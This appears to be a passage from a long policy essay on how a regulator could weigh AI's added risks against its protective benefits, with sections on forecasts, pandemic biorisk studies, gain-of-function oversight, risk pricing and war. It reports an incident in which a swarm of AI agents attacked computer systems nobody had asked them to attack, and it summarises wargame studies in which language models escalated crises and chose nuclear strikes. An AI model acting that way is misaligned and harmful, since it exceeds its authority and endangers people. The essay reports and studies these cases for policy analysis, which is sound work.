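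### Amodei's case for slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He also worried that within six to twelve months a badly aligned swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He had changed his mind about speed because of AI's growing role in building new AI and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

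He concluded that companies must improve their models more slowly. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company, having companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and seeking an agreement with authoritarian governments. He thought an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

In his November sequel, Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on what people choose to do. He rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Developers can add safeguards, train models carefully and hold back a model that looks wrong, and he thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

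The added risk depends on the choices people make, so a regulator needs to know how likely they are to make the right ones as well as the risk if they do. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 0.5% with good choices and 15% with bad ones. If there is a 70% chance of good choices, the added risk is about 4.9%. Someone who quotes only the 0.5% is assuming that the industry will behave well, and its leaders are least impartial about that part of the forecast.

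Other writers doubt that good choices by American companies would be enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The US lead over China is much shorter, so a deal between the two countries would probably be necessary. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

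The essays' call for slower progress is weak evidence about the chief executive's motives, because sincere worry and commercial advantage could both explain it. Slower progress seems to go against his own profits, but Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The leading company might lose little from a slowdown that binds everyone, and could even gain.

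Sacrifices that Anthropic makes alone would be better evidence. It committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and Amodei says it has given up revenue or part of its lead several times for its mission.

The claim in these essays most exposed to motivated reasoning is probably Amodei's claim that Anthropic, by operating responsibly, could make the overall risk from AI lower than if the company didn't exist. Nobody can observe the world without Anthropic, and he concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. He may still be right. He says other companies almost always take more interest in a responsible practice after a few job candidates tell them they chose Anthropic because of it. But this is a founder's impression of his company's influence, and his reasons for staying in business depend on it. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI couldn't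 be built safely, but the people making that judgement would lose a great deal by stopping.

Neither Amodei's forecast about disease nor his hopes for economic growth include a figure for protective benefit. He does say that well-directed AI will be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or misuse, but such defences would mostly reduce the risk that AI itself adds.

### Distrusting a claim without reversing it

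A biased speaker can still be right. Drug companies always have a reason to say their drugs work, and many of the drugs do. A regulator who knows about the bias can judge how much to trust the speaker's claims.

Suppose the managers would claim a protective benefit 95% of the time if it were real and 80% of the time if it weren't. Hearing the claim should raise the regulator's confidence that the benefit is real only from 50% to 54%, because the managers would probably have made the claim either way. A regulator who drops to 20% because the managers are biased is mistakenly treating their claim as evidence against the benefit.

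A company's admission of danger usually deserves more weight than its claim of protection. Suppose managers would admit to a serious danger 30% of the time if it existed and 5% of the time if it didn't. A regulator who was 50% confident that the danger was real should then be about 86% confident after an admission. The regulator can therefore reasonably treat the two halves of the company's case differently, because the same managers are less likely to exaggerate the 4% added risk than the five points of protection. This reason is weaker if talk of danger attracts money by making a company look powerful, although Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of extinction increases investment.

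Who offers evidence matters much less when others can check it. If the managers submit a well-run trial of their drug-design tool, the regulator can judge the trial by its methods, provided the company can't hide failed trials.

Critics have incentives too. Campaign groups need supporters, writers need readers, and people who have spent their careers on AI safety would find it awkward if the danger proved small. Critics are also self-selected, because the people most worried about AI are the most likely to study its risks. If bias alone justified cutting an estimate, a regulator would have to cut the critics' figures for added risk as well as the managers' figures for protection. The regulator needs to know how large each side's errors usually are.

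### Setting the size of a correction

Planners of roads and railways can correct optimistic forecasts with *reference-class forecasting*. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, developed the method from an idea of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. The planner finds a group of similar past projects, compares their forecasts with their results, and adjusts the new forecast by the usual error. A planner who needs a lower risk of an overrun makes a bigger adjustment.

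Flyvbjerg and his colleagues found that rail projects cost on average about 45% more than forecast, and that new rail lines carried only about half the passengers planners had predicted. Both errors made the projects look more worthwhile than they were. Road projects cost about 20% more than forecast but carried slightly more traffic than expected, so planners do not always exaggerate benefits.

The UK Treasury turned a similar record into standard adjustments for optimism. Its guidance gives a range for each type of project.

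| Type of project | Addition to the estimated capital cost |
|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 2% to 24% |
| Standard civil engineering | 3% to 44% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 6% to 66% |
| Equipment and development | 10% to 200% |

Planners start with the addition to the estimated cost at the top of the range, and can reduce it by showing that they have dealt with particular causes of overruns. An unusual bridge with an estimated cost of £100 million would start at £166 million. If its planners had dealt with half of the problem, the figure would fall to £133 million. An AI regulator could copy this feature, because it rewards a company for better evidence instead of applying a permanent penalty to all companies. The range is also widest for the least standard work, which novel AI would resemble most.

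If the AI company's errors were as large as rail planners' errors, its added risk would be 5.8%, its protective benefit would be about 2.4 points, and total risk would rise from 10% to about 13%. But there is no good reason to think that forecasts about superintelligence go wrong in the same way as rail forecasts.

Forecasts about AI make a closer reference class. Todd's rule of thumb implies multiplying the time company leaders expect by between one and three. Suppose the managers expect their system to start halving the background risk in year five of the fifty. If that risk is spread evenly over time, the system removes about 45% of it, which is more than the 37.5% needed to offset a 4% added risk. With a multiplier of three, the protection starts in year fifteen, the system removes only about 35%, and the plan fails. Applying a rule about months to decades is a guess, but the example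 shows that a fairly ordinary delay could eliminate the company's margin.

No one has yet built a reference class that compares how much protection from catastrophe developers promised with how much people got, which is the comparison that matters most. Until someone does, a precise percentage for the managers' optimism would be unjustified.

Companies could also exploit a correction they know about in advance. Flyvbjerg has long argued that some planners mislead on purpose. A manager who expects the regulator to halve every claimed benefit can claim ten points instead of five. A regulator needs independent estimates and penalties, as well as a formula, to counter strategic overstatement.

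A regulator could start a better record now by requesting dated forecasts of frequent events from any company that relies on a protective benefit. For example, the company might predict how many days its system will need to design a working drug against each of fifty known viruses, and an outside laboratory could test the results. The regulator could then measure the error in that company's forecasts about drug design.

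## Pandemics: AI as a danger and as a defence

Pandemics are a good case for comparing AI's risks and benefits, because the same knowledge of viruses can help someone start an outbreak or stop one. Researchers have also studied this danger unusually closely. They have surveyed experts, modelled the risk and run experiments testing what people without biology training can do with AI.

### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

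Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. They also estimated the risk if large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, gained particular abilities. The median rose to 1.5% if a model could match a top team of virologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting.

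The difference of 1.2 percentage points a year is a rough estimate of AI's added risk, partly because the 0.3%, like Ord's figures, may already account for progress in AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the 22 generalists, who had strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave similar answers. Superforecasters are often less worried than this. In a 2022 tournament described in Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, they generally gave biological catastrophes lower probabilities than experts did, except for those caused by natural pathogens.

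OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists by April 2025, within months of the survey. Both groups had expected this to happen much later, and most respondents thought it would be after 2030.

The forecast doesn't quite imply that the annual risk is now 1.5%. Someone who expects an ability after 2030 but is asked to imagine it arriving by early 2026 will probably imagine faster AI progress in general, so part of the rise to 1.5% may reflect other dangerous abilities that they would then expect by 2028.

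A later survey supports this caution. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists after o3 had passed the threshold. The respondents' median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the question also counted outbreaks that killed fewer people but did $1 trillion of damage. The two panels may have differed in other ways, but the second did not treat the test result as a fivefold increase in danger.

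The first panel also considered safeguards. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies kept their models proprietary and stopped users from bypassing restrictions, and the law made sellers of made-to-order genetic material check their customers and orders. Together, those measures would remove about nine-tenths of the increase. Checking orders would also help against attackers who don't use AI, and it doesn't require building a more powerful model.

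### A model of the lone attacker

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, modelled a narrower danger, an epidemic started deliberately by one person or a very small group. The model combines six quantities:

- how many people have various levels of training
- what share of them could make a virus
- what share the authorities would stop
- what share would try in a given year
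- how often an attack would grow into an epidemic
- how many people the epidemic would kill

In the AI scenario, another 10% of people with science or engineering degrees become able to make a virus as complex as influenza, and AI also helps attackers plan.

| Estimate | Annual risk without the AI advance | Annual risk with it |
|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, median expert | 0.3% | 1.5% |
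| Righetti (90% range) | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Righetti's 11 reviewers, median (90% range) | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |

The same unknowns affect both columns, so the large overlap between Righetti's ranges doesn't mean that AI might make no difference. For example, Righetti guesses that about three in ten million people with doctorates in laboratory biology would try to make a virus in a given year. If the true share were ten times lower in every group, both probabilities would fall about tenfold, and AI would still multiply the risk by about seven.

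The estimates in the three rows are fairly close, with the AI advance multiplying the risk by between five and seven. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were fully independent, because Righetti helped write the survey paper, and the model uses data from a forecasting survey as well as from past attacks and interviews.

### What novices could do with AI

Two studies from February 2026 tested how much AI helps people with little experience of biology, and at first sight their results conflict.

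*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a real laboratory. For eight weeks, 153 people, mostly undergraduates, worked without guidance on tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Everyone could use the internet, and half could also use leading AI models without their usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

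So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real difference. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, and usually got further before failing. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times, so AI could have doubled the chance of success or slightly reduced it. The models often recommended the wrong materials, and participants found YouTube more helpful than any single model.

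In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems to solve at a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (range 2.63 to 6.87) as those with only the internet. The study had expert scores for four of the eight problem sets, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison favours the novices a little. AI models working alone often did better than the novices with AI.

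These results conflict only if answering questions about laboratory work is a good measure of being able to do it. The test that o3 passed in 2025 was also a test of answers. A novice who gets a good answer from a model can still contaminate a sample or pick up the wrong bottle, and may not notice when an answer is wrong.

Before Hong and colleagues had results from the laboratory, Parry and colleagues asked their panel of forecasters to predict them. The forecasters had earlier expected AI to progress more slowly on the written test than it did, but they expected more progress in the laboratory than Hong and colleagues found.

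| Group | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Whole panel's median forecast | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists may have struggled to imagine how hard their routine work is for a beginner, though there were only 17 of them.

After learning the result, the panel changed its view of the danger only slightly. Among the 65 people who answered a second survey, the median forecast of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their forecasts, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. They also gave forecasts for a hypothetical repeat of the trial with newer models. The median was 0.7% if 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it, and 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded.

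### How concrete the danger is

Researchers have now measured AI's ability to give novices expert-level answers about biology. They have also tested whether AI lets novices do the laboratory work, and found that the models of mid-2025 mostly did not. Estimates of the later steps, in which someone decides to attack, avoids the police and starts an epidemic, still rest largely on judgement.

There is some evidence that people try to use AI to help develop biological weapons. In *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (Portside, 2026), epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina describes five cases published by Anthropic in which people used its Claude models for work that could assist biological weapons development. One case may have involved ties to a state or military research group. Anthropic banned the accounts. Jetelina points out that AI gave these people faster access to knowledge but did not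 remove the need for physical work.

The expert panel's 1.5% is an opinion about a chain of events, most of which nobody has observed, and expressing it as a percentage can make the danger look more concrete than it is. A critic who treats that figure as a measurement but calls AI's protection against pandemics speculative is holding the risk and the benefit to different standards.

The laboratory result also gives only limited reassurance about what a trained biologist could do with a current model. AI models have improved since mid-2025, and neither study tested people with laboratory training, who would have less trouble with the practical steps. A similar trial with newer models and more experienced people would be much more informative than another survey.

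### What AI could do to stop a pandemic

AI could help with most stages of the response to a new disease, but people and institutions would still have to do much of the work.

| Stage | How AI could help | What people would still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Notice unusual patterns in medical reports or samples | Collect the samples and report the outbreak |
| Vaccines | Analyse a new virus and propose designs | Run trials and make doses in bulk |
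| Treatments | Choose promising drugs to test | Show that a drug is safe and works in patients |
| Public health | Forecast where cases will rise | Staff clinics and persuade people to take part |

Early detection is valuable because epidemics grow exponentially. If cases double every week, finding an outbreak three weeks sooner could mean finding it at 100 cases instead of 800. Health workers have a much better chance of tracing the contacts of 100 people. But the gain disappears if officials take three weeks to believe the warning.

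Faster vaccine design may help less than people expect. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genetic sequence being published in January 2020. US regulators authorised the vaccine in December, after a trial in tens of thousands of people. An AI that had produced the same design instantly would have saved only a few days. It could have saved more time by helping scientists prepare vaccines against whole families of viruses in advance, or by finding ways to make doses faster.

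Besides the protein models described earlier, there is some evidence on diagnosis. Jetelina says a number of recent articles describe AI helping clinicians diagnose disease faster and with more confidence. But better diagnosis in an ordinary clinic falls far short of detecting a new epidemic.

The need for physical work limits both attackers and defenders, but unequally. Defenders have an advantage in that a vaccine company already has trained staff and equipment, so it can use good advice that a novice would waste. But an attacker needs to succeed only once, while the company must make millions of doses that are safe for almost everyone.

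Williams and colleagues, Righetti, and Parry and colleagues estimate how much AI might raise the risk of an epidemic. Their main figures don't include a matching estimate of how much AI-designed vaccines or better detection would lower it. Judging the net change from these figures alone would mean counting the benefit as zero.

A regulator should also be careful about subtracting a separate estimate of protection from the 1.5%. The experts estimated the chance that an epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people, which depends partly on how well the world responds. Some may already have allowed for AI helping with that response, in which case subtracting the benefit would count it twice.

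The comparison also depends on how protection is measured. Suppose AI delivers a vaccine months sooner and cuts the deaths in a pandemic from five million to two million. That saves three million lives, but it counts as no protection if the measure is the chance of an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. A fair comparison would measure both AI's risks and its benefits by expected deaths, or at several death thresholds.

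The same panel could assess both the danger and the defence by estimating annual deaths from all epidemics, including natural ones, with and without the AI. It could then estimate how those figures would change if, for example, AI cut the time needed to make the first hundred million vaccine doses by two months. The answers would still be opinions, but they would come from the same people and use the same scale.

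### How much defence would offset the danger

Suppose AI does raise the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%, and AI-assisted defences then cut the new risk by 60%. The remaining risk would be 0.6%, still twice the original level. Because AI raised the risk fivefold, defences would have to cut it by 80% to return it to 0.3%.

| Situation | Annual risk | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
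| Before the AI advance | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| After it, with no new defences | 1.5% | 14.0% |
| Defences cut the new risk by 60% | 0.6% | 5.8% |
| Defences cut the new risk by 80% | 0.3% | 3.0% |

Righetti's central estimates would require a cut of 85%, and the reviewers' medians would require about 83%. Any smaller cut would leave people worse off, even if the vaccines were very good.

Timing makes the requirement harder to meet. A dangerous ability can spread as soon as a company releases a model, while new vaccines and factories take years. If the annual risk stays at 1.5% for five years before defences bring it back to 0.3%, the total risk over the decade is about 8.7%, nearly three times the total without the AI.

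Preventing the increase is much easier than offsetting it. With the safeguards that the first panel considered, the risk after an AI advance was 0.4%, so defences would need to cut it by only 25% to restore the original 0.3%. A company that wants credit for its protective benefit therefore has good reason to spend on safeguards first.

The best reply for the company's managers is that defences against an engineered virus also work against natural ones. Suppose natural epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people have a 2% chance of occurring each year. AI then raises the total annual risk from 2.3% to 3.5%, ignoring the small chance of both kinds in one year. Defences that cut the risk of all epidemics by 34% would bring the total back to about 2.3%, and a 60% cut would bring it down to 1.4%, making people considerably safer than they were without the AI.

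This reply is much weaker for the very worst pandemics. Ord estimates that engineered pandemics are more than 300 times as likely as natural ones to cause an existential catastrophe, so protection against natural diseases does very little to reduce that risk. An attacker can also look for weaknesses in the defences, so a vaccine programme that halves deaths from natural outbreaks might do much less against a deliberate one.

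### The review of gain-of-function research

Governments have faced a similar trade-off over *gain-of-function research*. The controversial experiments in this field make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. Supporters say the work helps scientists recognise threatening viruses and prepare vaccines. Critics fear that a laboratory accident or malicious use of the results could cause the kind of pandemic the research was meant to prevent.

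The argument became heated in 2012, when two groups published experiments that had made a bird flu virus able to spread through the air between mammals. In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for some such research. The National Institutes of Health then gave the consultancy Gryphon Scientific a $1.1 million contract to assess the risks and benefits. The assessment was 1,001 pages long, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*.

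In Gryphon's *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, Casagrande, Meyer and Berger (2015) described their accident analysis as quantitative but their benefit analysis as "largely qualitative". For accidents, they modelled the chance that an infection would get out of a laboratory, the chance that the outbreak would spread beyond the local area, and the number of people it might then kill. For benefits, they described which gaps in public health each type of experiment could help to fill, whether safer methods could do the same, and what the obstacles were, but they gave no probability that any benefit would occur.

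A working group of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, based its draft report, *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), on this material. The group found that the risks and benefits could not be compared directly. It would have liked numbers for the benefits, but conceded that Gryphon's description might be the best possible with the available information.

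The risk estimates were also less certain than they looked. Gryphon couldn't establish how often accidents with ordinary pathogens would cause outbreaks, so it mostly reported how much more dangerous an altered virus was than an unaltered one. That ratio doesn't show how much risk the alteration adds, because a tenfold increase in a minute risk may matter less than a small increase in a large one. The working group thought twofold differences probably fell within the uncertainty of the data.

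The results depended heavily on the baseline. For pandemic flu, Gryphon compared altered viruses with the 1918 strain, one of the deadliest in history, and found that no alteration greatly increased the risk. The working group pointed out that the same experiments would have looked more dangerous if compared with a milder strain. An altered virus that scores 12 on a scale of danger is 20% worse than one that scores 10, but 12 times as bad as one that scores 1. An AI company could similarly make its new model look safer by comparing it with the most dangerous model already on the market.

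Some decisions were fairly easy even without a common scale. Experiments that help vaccine strains of seasonal flu grow faster provide a clear benefit that other methods can't, and the working group didn't consider them a significant risk. It recommended extra review for the small subset of research that could produce a virus both highly transmissible and highly virulent. It also concluded that some studies should not go ahead because their potential benefits don't justify the risks.

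A regulator could similarly approve a narrow AI tool that speeds up vaccine production without first calculating its exact effect on pandemic risk. Systems with large dangers and large but vague benefits are harder to judge, and Gryphon's review gave little help with those.

### Putting a price on the risk

Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, proposed a way to decide without calculating the benefits. They argued that experts can at least list the ways an accident might cause a pandemic, but not everything that research might discover. For example, scientists who recreated the 1918 flu virus faced criticism for promising vague future benefits. Some of them later said that their work had helped with the 2009 flu pandemic, which is plausible, but they were not neutral judges.

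Under the proposal, experts estimate the risk of a project and convert it into money. A research funder adds that sum to the project's cost, then decides as usual whether the science is worth the total. Suppose an experiment has a one in 10 million chance of starting a pandemic that kills 100 million people. The expected toll is ten deaths. If the government values preventing a death at $10 million, the risk adds $100 million, and an experiment with a budget of $1 million is treated as costing $101 million.

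One way to set the price is compulsory insurance. The law would make laboratories liable for accidents even when nobody had been negligent, and insurers would charge more for riskier work. Insurers would have a reason to estimate the risk carefully, because they would lose money if they underestimated it. A laboratory could lower its premium by becoming safer. Under existing rules, other people often pay for accidents. After foot-and-mouth disease escaped from a site at Pirbright in England in 2007, prosecutors couldn't seek damages because they couldn't show that any particular party was negligent. Farmers, consumers and the government bore the costs.

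Insurance works badly for the largest disasters. A pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people would bankrupt even the biggest insurers, so Farquhar and colleagues accept that the law might have to cap liability. In the example above, where the full damage would be $1,000 trillion, a cap of $10 billion would reduce the insurer's expected payout from $100 million to $1,000, and the premium would reflect almost none of the danger. Farquhar and colleagues think a sufficiently high cap would still make laboratories more careful, but they say regulators would have to handle the most extreme risks.

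The US nuclear industry has a version of this arrangement. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made operators strictly liable for accidents and required them to buy as much insurance as the market offered. Later amendments made companies share more than $10 billion of further costs. But the companies don't have to set that money aside, so the industry carries a large uninsured risk.

Insurance is also poorly suited to deliberate misuse. If a terrorist used a published result, a court would struggle to decide how much of the blame belonged to the scientists. Farquhar and colleagues therefore suggest that a government body could instead estimate the risk and charge the laboratory before the work begins, so that nobody has to prove afterwards who caused a disaster. However, politicians and researchers could press the body to keep its charges low, and unlike an insurer, it would not lose money by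 giving in.

Both versions need an estimate of absolute risk, which Gryphon had found so hard to produce. Righetti's range for the annual risk without an AI advance is 0.02% to 1.4%, so a price based on it could vary by a factor of 70. Farquhar and colleagues reply that an explicit guess is better than an implicit one because people can see it and argue about it. That is true, but the government's choice of guess would make a large financial difference to a developer.

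Righetti equates the extra risk in the AI scenario with about 12,000 expected deaths a year, or roughly $100 billion. A developer charged even a small share of that would have a strong reason to pay for safeguards.

The proposal also fits AI companies less well than research funders. A public funder can weigh the public benefits of research against the price of the risk, but a company earns only a small part of the value of the protection it provides. Charging it only for the risk it adds would give it too little reason to build protective tools.

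A government could correct this by paying for protection too, and it could wait for evidence first. For example, it could reward a company whose drug measurably cut deaths in an outbreak. It can't wait until after a catastrophe to charge a company for the risk, because the company would be unable to pay. This is a practical reason to act on weaker evidence of danger than of benefit, even if both estimates are equally uncertain. But it applies to payments, and doesn't justify treating an unproven benefit as zero when deciding whether to allow a system.

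### The US policy of 2026

The United States Government (2026) has since banned federal funding for the most dangerous gain-of-function research. Its July policy covers experiments that have a substantial risk of making a biological agent more dangerous in specified ways and could seriously harm society. The policy still instructs officials, in a footnote, to weigh a study's possible contribution to medical countermeasures against the harm it might do. Borderline projects need a full risk-benefit assessment and an independent review.

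Microbiologists have objected that the ban creates a danger of its own. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology said that the ban would impede the country's response to future outbreaks, and its chief strategy officer called for investment in safer facilities instead of "taking the risk of prohibiting research". Bostrom makes the same point about AI, that refusing a technology also carries risk. The microbiologists' objection would be stronger with an estimate of how many outbreaks the banned experiments would have helped stop.

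The policy does not cover most purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless it involves a country or organisation on a list of concerns. The rules apply once a researcher proposes to make such an agent. That puts the main control at the laboratory stage, where most of the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial failed. But the policy governs institutions that receive federal money, so it would not cover a lone attacker who had learned from an AI model how to work in a laboratory.

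## War: whether a reduction in risk could be shown

Bostrom expects aligned superintelligence to help states avoid war, and nuclear war is part of the background risk that the company's managers hope to reduce. This benefit is harder to test than a vaccine's because nobody can run the same international crisis twice, once with AI advice and once without it.

### Why states fight

War destroys things that both sides want, so two rational states should usually be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) what stops them. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100 units. Each has an even chance of winning all of it in a war, and each would lose 10 units from the fighting, whoever wins. Each can then expect 40 units from a war, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than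 40.

Fearon's first explanation is that leaders have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to bluff. If both states think they have a 70% chance of winning, each expects 60 units from a war, and no division of the 100 units can give both that much. Talking may not help, because each state can get a better deal by exaggerating, and a state that explains how it would win may make its plan less likely to work.

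Fearon's other main explanation is that states can't always trust each other's promises, since no higher authority enforces them. Suppose whichever state attacks first wins 70% of the time. Each now needs at least 60 to leave the other alone, so again no division satisfies both. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often this large, but smaller ones still narrow the range of settlements both states would accept.

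A shift in power causes a similar problem. If one state will soon have a 90% chance of winning, a later war would be worth nothing to its rival after costs, so the rival would have to accept almost any demand. If the rival fights now, it can still expect 40. Both would prefer a permanent even split to war, but the rising state can't guarantee that it won't demand more once it is stronger. The declining state may therefore attack even though both sides agree about who is stronger.

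### What AI could change

| Cause of war | How AI might help | How AI might make it worse |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals misjudge each other | Better information and support for negotiators | Hidden capabilities and more convincing bluffs |
| Striking first pays | Fewer false alarms and miscalculations | Threats to nuclear deterrence and less time to decide |
| Power is about to shift | Better checks on whether states obey treaties | A sudden lead for one state |

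Better information mainly helps with the first cause. If AI analysis convinced a government that its army would lose, the government might settle. But if the analysis showed that a rival would be much stronger in five years, the government might see a reason to attack now.

Treaty verification can make promises more reliable if it exposes cheating early enough for the other side to respond. Mistakes could do harm, though. Suppose an AI system flags 90% of the sites that break a treaty and 5% of those that obey it. If one site in a hundred breaks the treaty, only about 15% of the flags will be correct. Inspectors could check the flagged sites, but a government looking for an excuse to attack might not wait for the results.

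Nuclear-armed states deter each other because each expects to be able to retaliate after an attack. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, worries that powerful AI might find and strike nuclear submarines, influence the people who operate nuclear weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. He isn't sure any of this is feasible, but suspicion alone might make a government fear losing its weapons and tempt it to use them first. Faster decisions would add to the danger by leaving less time to check a warning.

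Amodei also warns that the leader in AI could use its AI to build better AI and keep pulling ahead. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's account to this race and argues that the risk of pre-emptive war is significant, especially because states can't commit to a settlement.

Amodei thinks AI will naturally tend to improve health, but in *Machines of Loving Grace* he sees "no strong reason" to believe it will also favour peace. He points out that both sides in a conflict can use AI, so he wants a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead in it, use it for military superiority, and share the benefits with countries that support the coalition. A secure lead might deter attacks, but a rival that saw the lead growing would have Fearon's reason to act early. Sharing the benefits might reduce that temptation if the rival believed the coalition would keep sharing them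 once it was dominant.

### Simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) describes early wargames that tested how language models behave in invented crises. Most models escalated the conflicts, and in rare cases the resulting arms races ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the rival's next move. They then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

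Models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear moves, including threats, that Payne examined.

In games with a deadline, GPT-5.2 always used nuclear weapons and won 75% of the time, whereas without a deadline it used them in 17% of its games and lost every game against the other models. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

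The simulation sometimes replaced a model's move with a more aggressive one and revealed the change only to that model. This happened at least once in 86% of the games. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars began this way, although the model had already chosen extreme moves. An AI adviser that reasoned well could still fail to prevent a war if the other side mistook an accident for an attack.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found much less nuclear use in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They gave eight models thousands of versions of 151 scenarios, varying details such as which country the model was advising, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but the models recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22%.

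Part of the difference from Payne's result arises because Payne counted nuclear use per game, while Jensen and colleagues counted it per answer. Payne's average game involved about 31 choices. The highest rate for any model in Jensen and colleagues' study was 1.9% per answer. At that rate, the chance of at least one nuclear use in 31 independent choices would be about 45%. Payne also had models play to win a long contest, while Jensen and colleagues asked models for advice on one decision at a time.

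The advice was often inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues put each escalation prompt to a model five times. The model gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the prompts. For 24%, it recommended a nuclear threat or attack in some runs but not others. A leader who asked only once could get an extreme recommendation by chance.

Results for arms control were also mixed, with each model recommending cooperation in between 28% and 59% of its answers. But the questions offered only two choices, to cooperate or not. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a small sample of these questions, the models chose it 14 times out of 24, and each time proposed cooperation with conditions. The original figures may therefore understate the models' willingness to negotiate.

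The language of a prompt can change a model's advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country that could destroy a defenceless rival. In a version where the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a nuclear launch in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. Five other models recommended a launch in most runs, whatever the language. The task encouraged this by presenting the decision as a game, telling the model to win, and guaranteeing victory if it launched.

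Some simulations suggest a benefit. In Chupilkin's *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), models played 80 games under each set of rules, repeatedly choosing between attacking and doing nothing.

| Rules | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
| The same, with public messages | 42.5% |
| Three players | 81% |
| Two players who know the game has ten rounds | 100% |

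The messages helped even though players could break the promises they made in them. But the models sent them to one another, so the result doesn't show that an AI mediator would help two human governments.

Simulations like these can show how particular models behave and which conditions make them more aggressive, and they are good at exposing faults such as inconsistent advice. They can't show how often AI would start or prevent a real war, because human leaders may ignore the advice, and the researchers chose the options and the rewards. Neither Payne's 95% nor the fall from 65% to 42.5% in Chupilkin's games is a good guide to the real world, but anyone who takes the first as a measure of the danger should also take the second as a measure of protection.

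Studies of people using AI would be more relevant. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes a system that talks privately with each side before a negotiation and writes a report for the human mediator. Researchers could compare negotiations with and without it. Success in ordinary disputes would support the claim that AI helps people find agreements, but it would be weaker evidence about disputes in which neither side can trust the other to keep an agreement.

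### How long the peace would have to last

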